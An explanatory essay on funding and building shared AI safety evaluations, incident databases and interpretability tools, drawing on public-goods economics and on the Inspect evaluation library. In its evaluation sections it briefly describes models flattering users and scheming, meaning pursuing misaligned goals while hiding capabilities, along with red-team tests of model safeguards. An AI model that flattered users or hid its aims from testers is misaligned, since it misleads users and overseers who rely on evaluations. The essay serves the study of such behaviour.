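# Who should provide shared AI safety evaluations, incident databases and interpretability tools

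## What are shared AI safety resources, and why are too few of them paid for?

Shared AI safety resources are evaluations, incident databases and interpretability tools that many organisations use to learn what AI systems can do and how they go wrong, and that none of them needs to build alone.

An evaluation is a set of tasks, with a way of scoring the results, that tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers, governments and university researchers often want to run the same evaluations. Inspect Evals, for instance, is an evaluation library, a maintained collection of ready-to-run tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, created it with two nonprofits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) reports that the library has more than seventy evaluations.

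An incident database is an organised, searchable record of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. One public example is the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. According to Atherton (2026), its numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026.

An interpretability tool is software or a computing service for reading and changing the computations inside a model, whereas an evaluation usually examines only the model's outputs. Outsiders can do this work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but the largest of these need more hardware than most university groups own. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic project, hosts large open-weight models so that researchers can experiment on them remotely.

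The state could use taxes to supply any of these resources, and only the state can compel anyone to hand over information. An industry body could provide them using dues from developers. Nonprofits and university groups already supply much of this work through grants, donations and volunteers' time. A single developer can also build a tool for its own use and give it away. All of these providers face the same funding problem, which economists explained decades before language models existed.

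### Public goods and club goods

The difficulty depends on two properties of a good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, as with food. It is excludable if its holder can keep people out, as with a cinema. Economists call goods with both properties, such as food and clothes, private goods. A public good has neither. National defence, for example, protects an additional resident without protecting others less, and nobody can withhold it from residents who have not paid. Other goods have only one of the properties. Club goods are excludable, and common-pool resources, such as fish stocks, are rivalrous.

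These categories shift with technology and law. Radio was a public good until digital encryption let broadcasters shut out listeners who had not subscribed. Similarly, an evaluation library on an open licence is a public good because its makers chose to publish it rather than keep it behind a login. The case for publishing is that an extra user costs almost nothing, so turning one away destroys a benefit and saves almost no money.

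Evaluations don't fit the scheme neatly. Any number of teams can run a published test without using it up. But a model that has trained on the questions and answers can score well from memory, and its score then no longer measures the ability being tested. One careless developer can therefore spoil a test for everybody. The obvious remedy is to keep the questions private and let only approved testers run them. This makes the evaluation a club good, but outsiders can no longer check the quality of the questions. An evaluation framework, the software for writing and running tests, doesn't have this weakness and can stay open.

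An incident record, by contrast, becomes more useful to all its readers with each new contributor, because someone looking for a pattern in, say, medical chatbots has more cases to compare. Reading it takes nothing from other readers. Its keepers can still reserve part of its value for some users. In an announcement about its funding, the AI Incident Database offered partner organisations in safety and compliance early and guaranteed access to incident data, though the record itself stays open.

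Interpretability software, like an evaluation framework, is a public good, but the computing time it needs is not, because an hour that one group uses on a processor is unavailable to any other group. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) classes computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent as private goods, since they are both rivalrous and excludable. A free computing service therefore has to ration its hours, for example by queue or by application. All of these open resources, not just interpretability tools, also depend on scarce labour. When a maintainer spends a morning on one user's bug report, that time is not available to other users.

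### How much is worth paying for

For an ordinary good, each buyer weighs the price against the benefit to that buyer. A single unit of a public good serves everyone at once, so the benefits to all users count together. Paul Samuelson, the economist who brought the theory into modern form in 1954, derived the condition for the right amount. Provision should grow up to the point where the users' marginal benefits, added up, equal the marginal cost:

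MB₁(Q) + MB₂(Q) + … + MBₙ(Q) = MC(Q)

Here Q is the quantity of the good, MB₁(Q) through MBₙ(Q) are the values of one more unit to each of the n users, and MC(Q) is the cost of that unit. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, uses a diagram to explain the difference between private and public goods. Demand curves for a private good add up horizontally, because each buyer takes a separate quantity at the same price, while those for a public good add up vertically, because everyone has the same quantity but values it differently.

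In an invented example, ten organisations could all use an evaluation library that grows in blocks of ten tests. Each block costs £60,000 a year to write, repair and update. Later blocks are worth less than earlier ones because the most useful tests are written first.

| Block | Yearly worth to each organisation | Yearly worth to all ten | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £20,000 | £200,000 | £60,000 |
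| Second | £14,000 | £140,000 | £60,000 |
| Third | £8,000 | £80,000 | £60,000 |
| Fourth | £3,000 | £30,000 | £60,000 |

By Samuelson's condition, the library should have three blocks. Together they are worth £420,000 a year to the ten organisations and cost £180,000. A fourth would cost twice what it is worth to them. But if each organisation decides alone, there will be no library, because none will spend £60,000 on the first block to get £20,000 of benefit.

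The ten organisations could agree to split the bill evenly. Each would pay £18,000 for a benefit of £42,000, leaving it £24,000 better off. But an organisation that stays out while the other nine pay can still download the open library and keep the full £42,000. All ten can work this out, so each has a reason to leave the bill to the others, which economists call the free-rider problem.

People free ride less than they would if they were purely self-interested. In the experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, players receive some money and choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Purely self-interested players would contribute nothing. Players typically contribute between 40% and 60% of the total that would be best for the group, and more if they can talk face to face. Contributions shrink over successive rounds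 but never reach zero. The players were mostly students with small stakes, so this is weak evidence about laboratories and ministries, but the decline fits a familiar pattern in which volunteers help at a project's launch and gradually stop.

With a membership fee, the ten organisations put the library behind a login and charge £18,000 to use it. This stops free riding, but it also excludes users who value the library at less than the fee. A small university group that would gain £10,000 a year stays out, although letting it in would cost nothing. If three members leave, the third block is worth only £56,000 to the remaining seven, so they drop it. If three more leave, the last four will pay for just one block. Mancur Olson, whose work on collective action the Stanford entry discusses, held that large organisations without compulsory membership must also offer members a private benefit to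 get them to join. British lighthouses were funded in a comparable way. Ships at sea could not be made to pay for the light, so ports charged them when they docked. The incident database's offer of early data works on the same principle.

With **a tax-funded grant**, a ministry pays the £180,000 and opens the library to everyone. The university group gets access, and the total benefit rises to £430,000. But the ministry has to guess at the figures in the table. The users know them better, and they have a reason to understate them if their own tax bill depends on the answer, or to overstate them if someone else is paying. Taxes also do harm by changing how people work and invest, and *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) states Samuelson's rule only for taxes without this effect. If raising a pound cost the economy £1.25, each block would cost £75,000 and three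 would still be worth having, but at £1.40 the third would not. Public money appears to displace little private money, at least for American public radio, where the studies in the Stanford entry found that a dollar from government displaced 12 to 19 cents of private giving.

**One dominant user.** Suppose that one of the ten is a large developer that values every block four times as much as each of the others does, at £80,000 for the first, £56,000 for the second and £32,000 for the third. It buys the first block, which is worth more to it than the £60,000 price, but not the second, which is worth less. A second block would be worth £182,000 to the ten together and a third £104,000, but nobody buys either. The other nine organisations get ten tests free, though the tests are those that suited the developer. Varian proves a general version of this in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Where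 contributions add up and each party's cost per unit of effort is constant, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride.

The example makes all these arrangements look better than they are, because it counts only benefits to the ten organisations. The tests also benefit people whom a faulty model would have harmed, and those people have no part in the decision. Willingness to pay also depends on how much money an organisation has. Bergstrom's lecture shows that the right quantity of a public good generally shifts with the distribution of income, so adding up what users would pay gives a rich developer's wishes more weight than a poor university department's, however good the department's reasons.

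### When contributions do not simply add up

A library grows when people add tests to it. Other shared goods do not work like that, and Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the difference changes how much free riding to expect. Write x₁ to xₙ for what each of n parties contributes and X for what the community ends up with:

- total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = the smallest of the contributions
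- best shot: X = the largest of the contributions

Varian uses city walls to illustrate how a shared good can depend on individual contributions in different ways. The strength of a single wall may depend on the combined work of all its builders, or on its lowest point. If there are several walls, one behind another, perhaps only the highest matters.

Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is milder in the weakest-link case than under total effort, and worse in the best-shot case. A party that slacks in the weakest-link case lowers the result for everyone, including itself, so it cannot free-ride on the others. In the best-shot case, one good effort is enough, so everybody can hope that somebody else will make it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction on players who moved in sequence, and the results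 strongly confirmed it.

Varian's model qualifies it in two ways. With constant costs per unit of effort, he finds the best-shot case no worse than total effort, because a single party does all the work in both. The weakest-link case discourages free riding, but the party with the least to gain relative to cost sets the level of effort, because the others have no reason to do more. Adding parties whose costs differ therefore tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, since each newcomer may have even less to gain relative to cost.

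A single hard evaluation is close to a best-shot good. One excellent test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is worth more than five mediocre ones, and everyone would use the excellent one if they could. The library of evaluations as a whole is closer to total effort, because tests of deception do not replace tests of hacking and each contribution adds coverage. Interpretability software also looks like best shot, because researchers tend to settle on the tool that works and the second-best one adds little. The theory predicts the worst free riding in best-shot cases, but it also suggests a fairly cheap remedy, since one funder paying one capable team would solve most of the problem.

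Incident records are harder to classify. When a record is used simply as a collection of cases, its value depends on total effort, and each press report a volunteer adds improves it. But a press report can seldom replace what the developer knows about its own failure. If the purpose is to compare developers or estimate how often a kind of failure happens, the record is only about as good as its least forthcoming contributor allows, which makes it close to a weakest-link good. Adding volunteers won't fix that, because the missing information has to come from developers who are reluctant to share it and need some incentive or requirement to do so.

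Blomquist and colleagues also apply Hirshleifer's three cases to AI safety, but divide the field differently. They class the joint development of safety assessment standards as aggregate effort, basic safety capability and monitoring in every country as weakest link, and breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) as best shot. Their examples are mostly tasks for states. Which case applies to a shared tool depends more on how people want to use it than on what kind of tool it is.

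### Paying for a thing and making it

The word "provide" covers two jobs. *The Organization Of Local Public Economies* (1987), a report on local government by the US federal Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, separates them using the example of refuse collection. A town provides the service when it decides on two collections a week, raises the money and checks the work. Whoever drives the lorries produces the service, whether that is the town's own staff, a neighbouring town or a private firm.

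The commission argued that the two jobs often call for organisations of different sizes. This also applies to AI safety tests. A test that benefits thousands of people is best paid for by someone who can collect money from thousands of people, but half a dozen good engineers may be enough to write it. Separating the jobs also solves a problem in Varian's model, in which the party that cares most about a shared system ends up doing the work even when another party could do it more cheaply. Varian calls this party the "wrong" agent. If the party that cares most can hire the one with the lowest costs, this problem goes away, though too little work may still get done.

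The commission distinguishes provision and production from governance, which is the set of rules under which providers and producers are established and deal with each other. A law that requires developers to report incidents is part of governance. It does not determine who pays for the database or who runs it.

Shared resources also need work after release. A test stops working when the software it depends on changes. Users find errors in the scoring, or the questions leak into training data. Arcadia Impact, the former manager of Inspect Evals, listed among its objectives coverage of researchers' needs, quality requirements for the evaluations and quick answers to users and contributors. All of these are continuing tasks. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the library, according to its *Inspect Evals* page. In the announcement that offered early data to partners, the AI Incident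 Database wrote that it needs "sustaining funding in addition to project funding".

Funders find the first release more appealing than upkeep because it has a date, a result and often a paper with authors' names on it. Upkeep has none of these, and a lack of it is hard to notice at first because a neglected test still runs and produces a score. That is why the invented library above has a yearly cost. A donor who paid £180,000 once for three blocks would have bought the ten organisations one year of a working library. After that, the library would slowly decline, and each organisation could leave it to the others to stop the decline.

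### AI safety as a global public good

The most direct attempt to apply this theory to AI came out on 11 March 2025 from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen authors from institutions in Europe, the United States, China and the Gulf, ask whether AI safety is a global public good like a stable climate. They argue that markets may supply too little of it because a company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture the benefits to everyone else. Companies, states and research institutions can each invest too little, hoping to benefit from the others' investment.

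Their study is conceptual. It offers a research agenda instead of policy proposals and does not estimate the size of the shortfall. They also point out a drawback of their framing. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few developers and states that build the most advanced systems may find it easier to avoid theirs. Poorer countries may also see safety requirements as slowing their development.

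The study applies the term "public good" mainly to the outcome, a world in which AI systems do not cause disasters, and states that the tools for getting there may be excludable or rivalrous. The fact that everyone would benefit from safe AI therefore does not by itself show that a particular benchmark or database deserves public money. That requires an argument like the one in the table, about who would use the resource, what it would be worth to them and whether they would pay.

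The study's most useful point is that sharing AI safety work can spread danger as well as reduce it. This tension is missing from ordinary public-goods theory, where more sharing of a good such as a lighthouse is always better. Blomquist and colleagues call it the "safety-capability paradox" and give interpretability as an example, since a better understanding of a model's internals may help people both to supervise it and to build more powerful and riskier applications. States that compete with each other will then hesitate to share safety advances, even where sharing would make everyone safer.

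The paper considers some safety work separable from advances in capability, including monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response procedures and transparency tools for auditing. It considers other work entangled with those advances, such as technical alignment research (making systems pursue the aims that their makers intend). Evaluation frameworks appear on both lists, as separable when they assess safety properties and as entangled when they require sophisticated AI reasoning. That seems right, and it means that no single answer covers all evaluations. A test of whether a model flatters its users can be published openly, but a detailed test of whether it can plan a biological attack would give readers some of what they need to plan one.

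For the entangled cases, they suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure, so that the principles and methods become public but the sensitive details do not. This deliberately turns a public good into a club good, for security rather than revenue. It requires a gatekeeper whom developers, governments and outside researchers all trust, and somebody has to pay for that too.

### Do developers not have reasons of their own?

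This argument may underrate self-interest. A developer whose model fails in a hospital or a bank loses customers and may end up in court, so developers need tests to learn what their models can do before release and tools to find out why the models misbehave. Once a developer has built these for itself, publishing them costs little and wins some goodwill. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a good to supply it alone. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to great powers, but it fits a handful of very rich AI companies at least as well. They also warn that framing safety research as a public good could backfire, because a company that expects to pay for research it must share may do less of it.

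The objection is sound against the prediction that no shared resources will exist without public money, but weaker against the claim that there will be too few. The large developer in the example had a strong private reason to pay, yet it paid for only one block out of three because it considered only its own benefit. A developer with a private reason to run a test may also have no private reason to share it, to keep it running for outsiders after the company has moved on, or to include the questions on which its own model does badly.

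AI developers probably have the most reason to share interpretability software and evaluation frameworks, which they use every day and can publish without embarrassment. They have hardly any reason to share incident records, because the company that reports a failure takes the legal risk and the bad press, while its competitors and the public benefit from the lesson. The founder of the AI Incident Database writes that efforts on safety data are "likely at an impasse" and that companies need to bring their legal and engineering departments closer together.

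Governments can strengthen the private incentive to prevent failures. Varian models two parties whose efforts to prevent a failure add up. If the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost must pay a fine equal to the other's losses, effort rises to the best level for both. A similar fine might get AI developers to test more, but it might also make them share less, because a company that expects to pay for every failure on record has more reason to keep its records private.

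## Who should build which safety evaluations?

The organisation that pays for a test need not be the one that makes it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for deciding who should make each test. The paper came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which also produced the public-goods study by Blomquist and colleagues. One of its fifteen authors worked at the UK institute. Others worked at Apollo Research and SecureBio, which build tests and could receive some of the grants the paper recommends.

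They use "developing" an evaluation to mean everything that happens before anyone runs it. This includes working out how a harm could come about, turning that into a question a test can answer, writing the tasks, finding the prompts and tools that bring out the model's full ability, and deciding how to score the results. Running the test and judging the result are separate jobs, but they overlap with development, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was made, and prompts that work on one model may need rewriting for the next.

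### Four routes and a two-step sort

The paper compares four ways of getting a test built:

- A government AI institute builds it alone, perhaps with advice from other officials. This protects secrets and keeps AI companies at a distance, but it is expensive and does nothing to build up other test-makers.
- The institute builds it together with specialists on contract. It gains their expertise and can still use classified material, at some cost in coordination.
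- A public body, a foundation or an AI company funds a third party, which then works independently. Several teams can try unusual ideas or replicate each other's results, but the funder knows less about the quality of the work.
- An AI company builds it. The company has the most expertise and can do it cheaply, but it has an interest in a flattering result.

Thurnherr and colleagues announce nine criteria for choosing between these routes in their abstract and number eight in the body. Four concern the risk:

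- how rare the relevant subject knowledge is
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgent it is (if serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, the quickest builder should do it)
- how closely the builder's incentives match the public's, which matters more as the possible harm grows

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the builder needs
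- what development costs
- what technical skill it takes
- how easily a public body could verify that somebody else's test works, from its documentation, its use of accepted standards or replication by other researchers

The decision-maker first rules out candidates who lack the skills, clearances, model access or money to build the test. The next questions are who among the rest would produce an effective test fastest and who is independent enough given the stakes. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, the decision-maker also asks whether officials would notice if its test didn't work, and how soon.

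### A weapons test and a flattery test

The paper's first worked example is a test of whether a model would give detailed instructions for making an advanced biological weapon. The testers attack the model's safeguards with something close to white-box access, which lets them examine and alter its internal workings instead of only sending it prompts.

An AI company has the model and the engineers to build this test but lacks the classified information. Some private staff hold clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues consider large-scale work on classified material difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material. A university group would probably lack both the classified information and the model. A government institute can call on the state's own weapons experts, and it can negotiate for access to the model or rely on a law that requires it. So the state is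 the only capable candidate, perhaps with a few cleared contractors. Suitability hardly matters when there is only one capable candidate, but it also favors the state, because the potential harm is vast and officials have no standard method for checking another builder's work. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments build this test in-house.

That division depended almost entirely on classification, so the main question is whether a test needs classified material. The paper's second example is slightly different, and concerns whether a model could help someone towards a biological weapon by supplying information that is already public. Researchers can test this with a human-uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Such a study needs biologists but no secrets and little access to the model, and here the paper recommends funding several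 third parties, and possibly requiring companies to build tests that officials can verify. The paper also warns against overestimating the need for clearances, since much biological testing can cover ordinary laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The wording of the question therefore largely determines who builds the test, and an agency that wants to keep the work can word the question so that it requires classified material.

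The paper contains no worked example for flattery or deception, but its questions apply to both. To test for flattery, a researcher might ask a model to judge a mediocre business plan, presented once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. This takes ordinary access, a modest budget and careful writing. A company, a government institute, a university department or a consumer group could all do it, so the choice depends on which is best suited. The company would probably be fastest, but a model that pleases users may also keep them as customers, which gives the company a reason to make its test lenient. However, anyone can rerun a published flattery test and read the answers, so a bad one would not stay in use for long. Grants to a few third parties look like the best route, because the test needs so few resources that having independent groups build it would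 cause little delay. A company's published test would be an acceptable substitute.

Deception is harder to evaluate because a tester who doesn't know the truth can't tell a model that lies well from an honest one. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, uses "scheming" to mean that a model pursues misaligned goals while hiding its capabilities or objectives. Thurnherr and colleagues think deception is difficult to assess without methods that examine a model's inner workings. Those methods require access to the model's internals, which limits the work to the developer, outsiders it gives access to, and researchers who study open-weight models and hope their results apply to other models.

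| | Weapons test with classified knowledge | Flattery test | Deception test using model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive material | State secrets | None | The developer's trade secrets |
| Model access | Extensive | Ordinary use | Extensive |
| Who could build it | The state | Almost anyone | The developer, or outsiders it admits |
| Can others verify it? | Hardly | Yes | Partly |
| Likely route | In-house | Grants to third parties | Third parties with negotiated access, alongside the developer |

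The last column involves the most judgement. The developer has the best access but also the strongest reason to find nothing. Officials would struggle to tell a good deception test from a broken one, since a low score could mean an honest model, a poor test or a model that hid its behaviour. One option is what the paper calls brokering, in which a government institute negotiates model access for third parties. But this takes time, and someone who expects dangerous deception within a year may reasonably prefer whichever team is quickest. The criteria are unweighted, so they cannot settle a conflict between urgency and independence.

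Verifying an evaluation also depends on science that is not yet settled. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that evaluators have not agreed on what makes an evaluation good. Government institutes have begun to write down common practice. A document from their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) covers how to design, code, run and debug automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers. Officials can use it to check somebody else's benchmark, but it does not cover human-uplift studies.

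### Public and private questions

Anyone can check and reuse a published test. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, reports that the UK and US institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release using LAB-Bench (biology), Cybench (hacking) and tasks from the nonprofit METR. It cites these as examples of benchmarks from its own grant programme, so this is a funder describing its own grants. The institutes' use of the tests doesn't show that they are good, but most academic tests are not adopted by two governments.

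Keeping a test private makes it harder for models to memorise and gives attackers no guidance, but readers of the score have to take the questions and the scoring on trust. Secrecy therefore affects who should build a test. The paper accepts a conflict of interest at an AI company when outsiders can verify the company's work. They can't verify a private test, so a company's private test of its own model is weak evidence to them. A state agency has no model to sell, but outsiders still can't see whether its questions are good or whether it treats all companies alike.

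*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a US executive order of 2 June 2026, directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Thurnherr and colleagues had earlier recommended a different approach for a similar kind of test, black-box tests of cyber misuse, in which testers only send prompts and read the answers. They favored grant-funded third parties and perhaps mandatory company tests, because much of the necessary knowledge is not classified.

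The government has a reasonable case for keeping its benchmarks classified, since a list of the hardest attacks known to the NSA would be useful to attackers. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, welcomed classified benchmarks as a step towards managing security risks more systematically. The objection is about accountability. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, claims that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. If that is right, the voluntary test in practice determines what can be released, under rules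 nobody outside can read. In September the group joined organisations as far apart politically as the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity in a letter asking for the framework's public release.

Safety tests can be classified even if the rules for when they apply are public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests pairing classified tests with public criteria based on computing power or capability, much as export controls use published processor speeds. Developers would then know whether the review applied to them without seeing the test questions.

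Held-out sets split the questions themselves. Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions, publishes 200 at random and keeps 800 back. A model scores 90% on the published questions and 70% on the hidden ones, or 74% overall. If it had never seen either set, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.74 × 0.26 × (1/200 + 1/800)) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. Luck would rarely produce a gap above seven points, so a gap of twenty strongly suggests that the model trained on the published questions. With only 20 published and 80 hidden questions, the standard error rises to 11 points and the same gap could be chance. The method thus suits large sets of short questions better than a dozen elaborate hacking tasks.

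Outsiders can judge the style and difficulty of the hidden questions from the published sample. Someone other than the developer still has to keep the hidden questions, and they can leak during testing because a model on a company's servers receives every question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the same problem for classified tests among its open questions and mentions guarantees of data deletion and testing on government hardware in secure facilities as possible answers.

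Tiered access gives different testers, and different readers of the results, different amounts of information. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends common definitions of black-, grey- and white-box access, with security controls that give each tester only the access the work requires. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the company and an oversight body receive the full report. A business that uses the model would learn how it performs in that business's own setting, standards bodies would get anonymous patterns across many tests, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. The public would still have to trust someone, but at least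 one body other than the tester and the company would see the full report. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not improve its result by withholding access.

### Companies, the state or outsiders?

AI companies can test a model before anyone else has it, and they know how they trained it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) gave developers the primary responsibility for evaluating their systems because of this knowledge, but considered outsiders best placed to study effects on society. Testing expertise has also increasingly consolidated in the private sector, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Many governments let companies evaluate their own systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI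 Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, while 30 allowed an independent third party.

But a company also chooses which risks to test for. Even honest tests may cover only the risks its staff worry about, and outsiders never see the tests it decided against. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest making companies register safety tests in advance and report on those they develop. This would still use the companies' expertise while letting outsiders see some of their choices.

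The case for government evaluators is that they have security clearances and answer to voters instead of shareholders. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, accepts part of this case. Its *FMF Response* describes the US standards agency NIST and the national laboratories as well placed to refine the science of evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that, with roughly five developers at the frontier, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch.

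Thurnherr and colleagues point out that a state monopoly on testing would have a single point of failure, because governments can cut an institute's budget. Keeping a test secret also gives up some of the legitimacy that was the reason for choosing the state. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies* that effective public auditing of advanced AI might take hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. Contractors relieve the shortage of specialists, and a small security-cleared team may be the best way to build a weapons test. But contractors usually work to the institute's specification, so although they add knowledge and labour, they may not raise new questions.

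Third parties can bring those new questions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that outside evaluators have a diversity that developers cannot match, and that society needs assessments free of commercial ties. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that automation is the right tool for finding failures within a known threat, but that people unlike the developers have the advantage in discovering threats nobody has catalogued. It draws a comparison with clinical trials, where goodwill had not been enough and a 1993 guideline from the US drug regulator made evaluating differences between men and women a standing expectation. The note therefore asks for a recurring budget line for non-Western evaluation.

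So far this variety is mostly potential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that a handful of nonprofits and government-backed institutes employ only a few hundred full-time staff to evaluate the safety of the most advanced models. Many evaluators also share professional circles and views of AI risk with the companies' own staff. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on other researchers, describe this as a possible "monoculture". Funding several third parties from the same small circle would allow results to be replicated but add little variety. Third parties that depend on developers' fees also have a conflict of interest.

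### Control over the machinery, and the missing test of outcomes

Thurnherr and colleagues ask whether a test-maker can get access to a model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, also ask who can take that access away. Trager is an author of both papers. The newer paper distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs.

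Adan and two colleagues coded twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025 for who controlled the design and resources and how independent the teams were. Where African teams designed the work but outsiders controlled the resources, the teams never had more than partial independence. Only two projects, Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa, reached a high level, and in both the African team controlled design and resources. Both worked with modest resources. Sunbird used about 20 hours of processor time for one of its studies, and SAfriSenti had no external funding. The researchers acknowledge that the result is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. With only twelve cases, the result is a pattern rather than a statistical finding.

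Three joint exercises by government institutes showed a similar division of work. In 2025 Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a test of AI agents, but according to the published reports, the exercise's lead ran them. Canada has no documented role in running models either, so poverty does not fully explain the division. Automated grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya's institute, which was best placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, had little control over the grading tools.

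The four routes have a weakness here, because Thurnherr and colleagues group all funded third parties together, whether the money comes from a public body, a foundation or an AI company. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the grant's term, but free computing credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. A flattery test that depends on such credits might be designed independently and still stop when the credits expire.

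Kalkar and colleagues raise a separate question about who will use the results. They object that current plans for outside verification focus on the most advanced models and catastrophic harm. An employer who wants to screen job applicants with an AI system needs to know how that system treats applicants, which a test of the underlying model for weapons knowledge doesn't show. None of the eight numbered criteria covers who will use the results. Adding this consideration could change who should build an evaluation, because an employer or a hospital may know more about a product's failures in use than its developer or a security agency does.

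Nobody appears to have tested the Oxford Martin framework against outcomes. It adapts the work of Stein and colleagues, who compared nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. They found more public involvement where information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, and risks were uncertain or could hurt outsiders. In aviation, public bodies help to develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it, while for the security of radio devices they mainly supervise private auditors. But Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the audits work. They assumed that a regime is effective when the auditor's characteristics fit the risk, and the framework rests on the same assumption.

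A fair trial would compare tests of the same ability produced by different routes on their cost, the time they took, the errors that others later found, and how well they predicted problems after release. Hacking is the obvious place to start, because grants have already paid for public tests such as Cybench and the executive order calls for a classified one. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the comparison depends on how much the government chooses to share.

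## What does it take to keep an evaluation library working?

Every evaluation needs repairs after its release, whoever built it. The best-documented example of this work comes from two open-source projects that started at AISI, Inspect and Inspect Evals. Inspect is an evaluation framework, and Inspect Evals is a library of tests that run on it. Jay, the library's head of technology and standards, explained in a forum comment that different teams run the two projects.

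### Inspect, the framework

A test in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of questions and answers, a "solver" that gets a response from the model, and a scorer that marks the response. *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for the framework, gives an example that tests how well a model can keep track of what the people in a story know. In one question, Chloe moves some boots from the bathtub to the pantry after Jackson has left, and the model has to say where the boots were at the beginning. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and then prompts it to criticise and revise that answer. The scorer uses a language model to compare the result with the correct answer, "bathtub". In harder tests, the model writes and runs its own programs, and Inspect confines these to a sandbox, an isolated environment where they cannot damage the tester's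 computer.

JJ Allaire, founder of the software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI, according to Husain's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (2025). AISI published the code in May 2024 and came to use it for nearly all its automated evaluations. Other organisations then began to improve it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to the framework, and METR has built its own testing platform on it.

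Some users had working alternatives. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the company had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework, but switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating others' work. The theory predicts this for a best-shot good. AISI needed the framework for its own work every day, so it had a private reason to build it well.

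Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation software. When Anthropic announced that it was handing Petri, its set of alignment tests, to Meridian, it listed Inspect among Meridian's tools. But the code remains in the UK government's GitHub account, and AISI still presents Inspect as part of its toolkit. Authority over Inspect therefore seems to be divided between Meridian's engineers and AISI. It is less clear who pays for the work. Allaire was on AISI's technical staff when the project began, but neither Anthropic nor AISI named a funder for Meridian's current work in their announcements.

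Some of the work on Inspect has been close to unpaid, by a contributor of a kind few projects can plan on finding. Duong, a software engineer, asked for a grant to spend a few months improving it, and Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave him $10,000 and later another $10,000. Duong worked on the project for seven months, the last five without pay. The maintainers accepted 56 of his code changes, 28 to the framework, 25 to the library and three to related tools. Meridian based two of its software packages partly on his code. Duong estimated that replacing his industry salary would take about $15,000 a month, and the grants came to less than $3,000 for each month he worked.

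### Inspect Evals, the library

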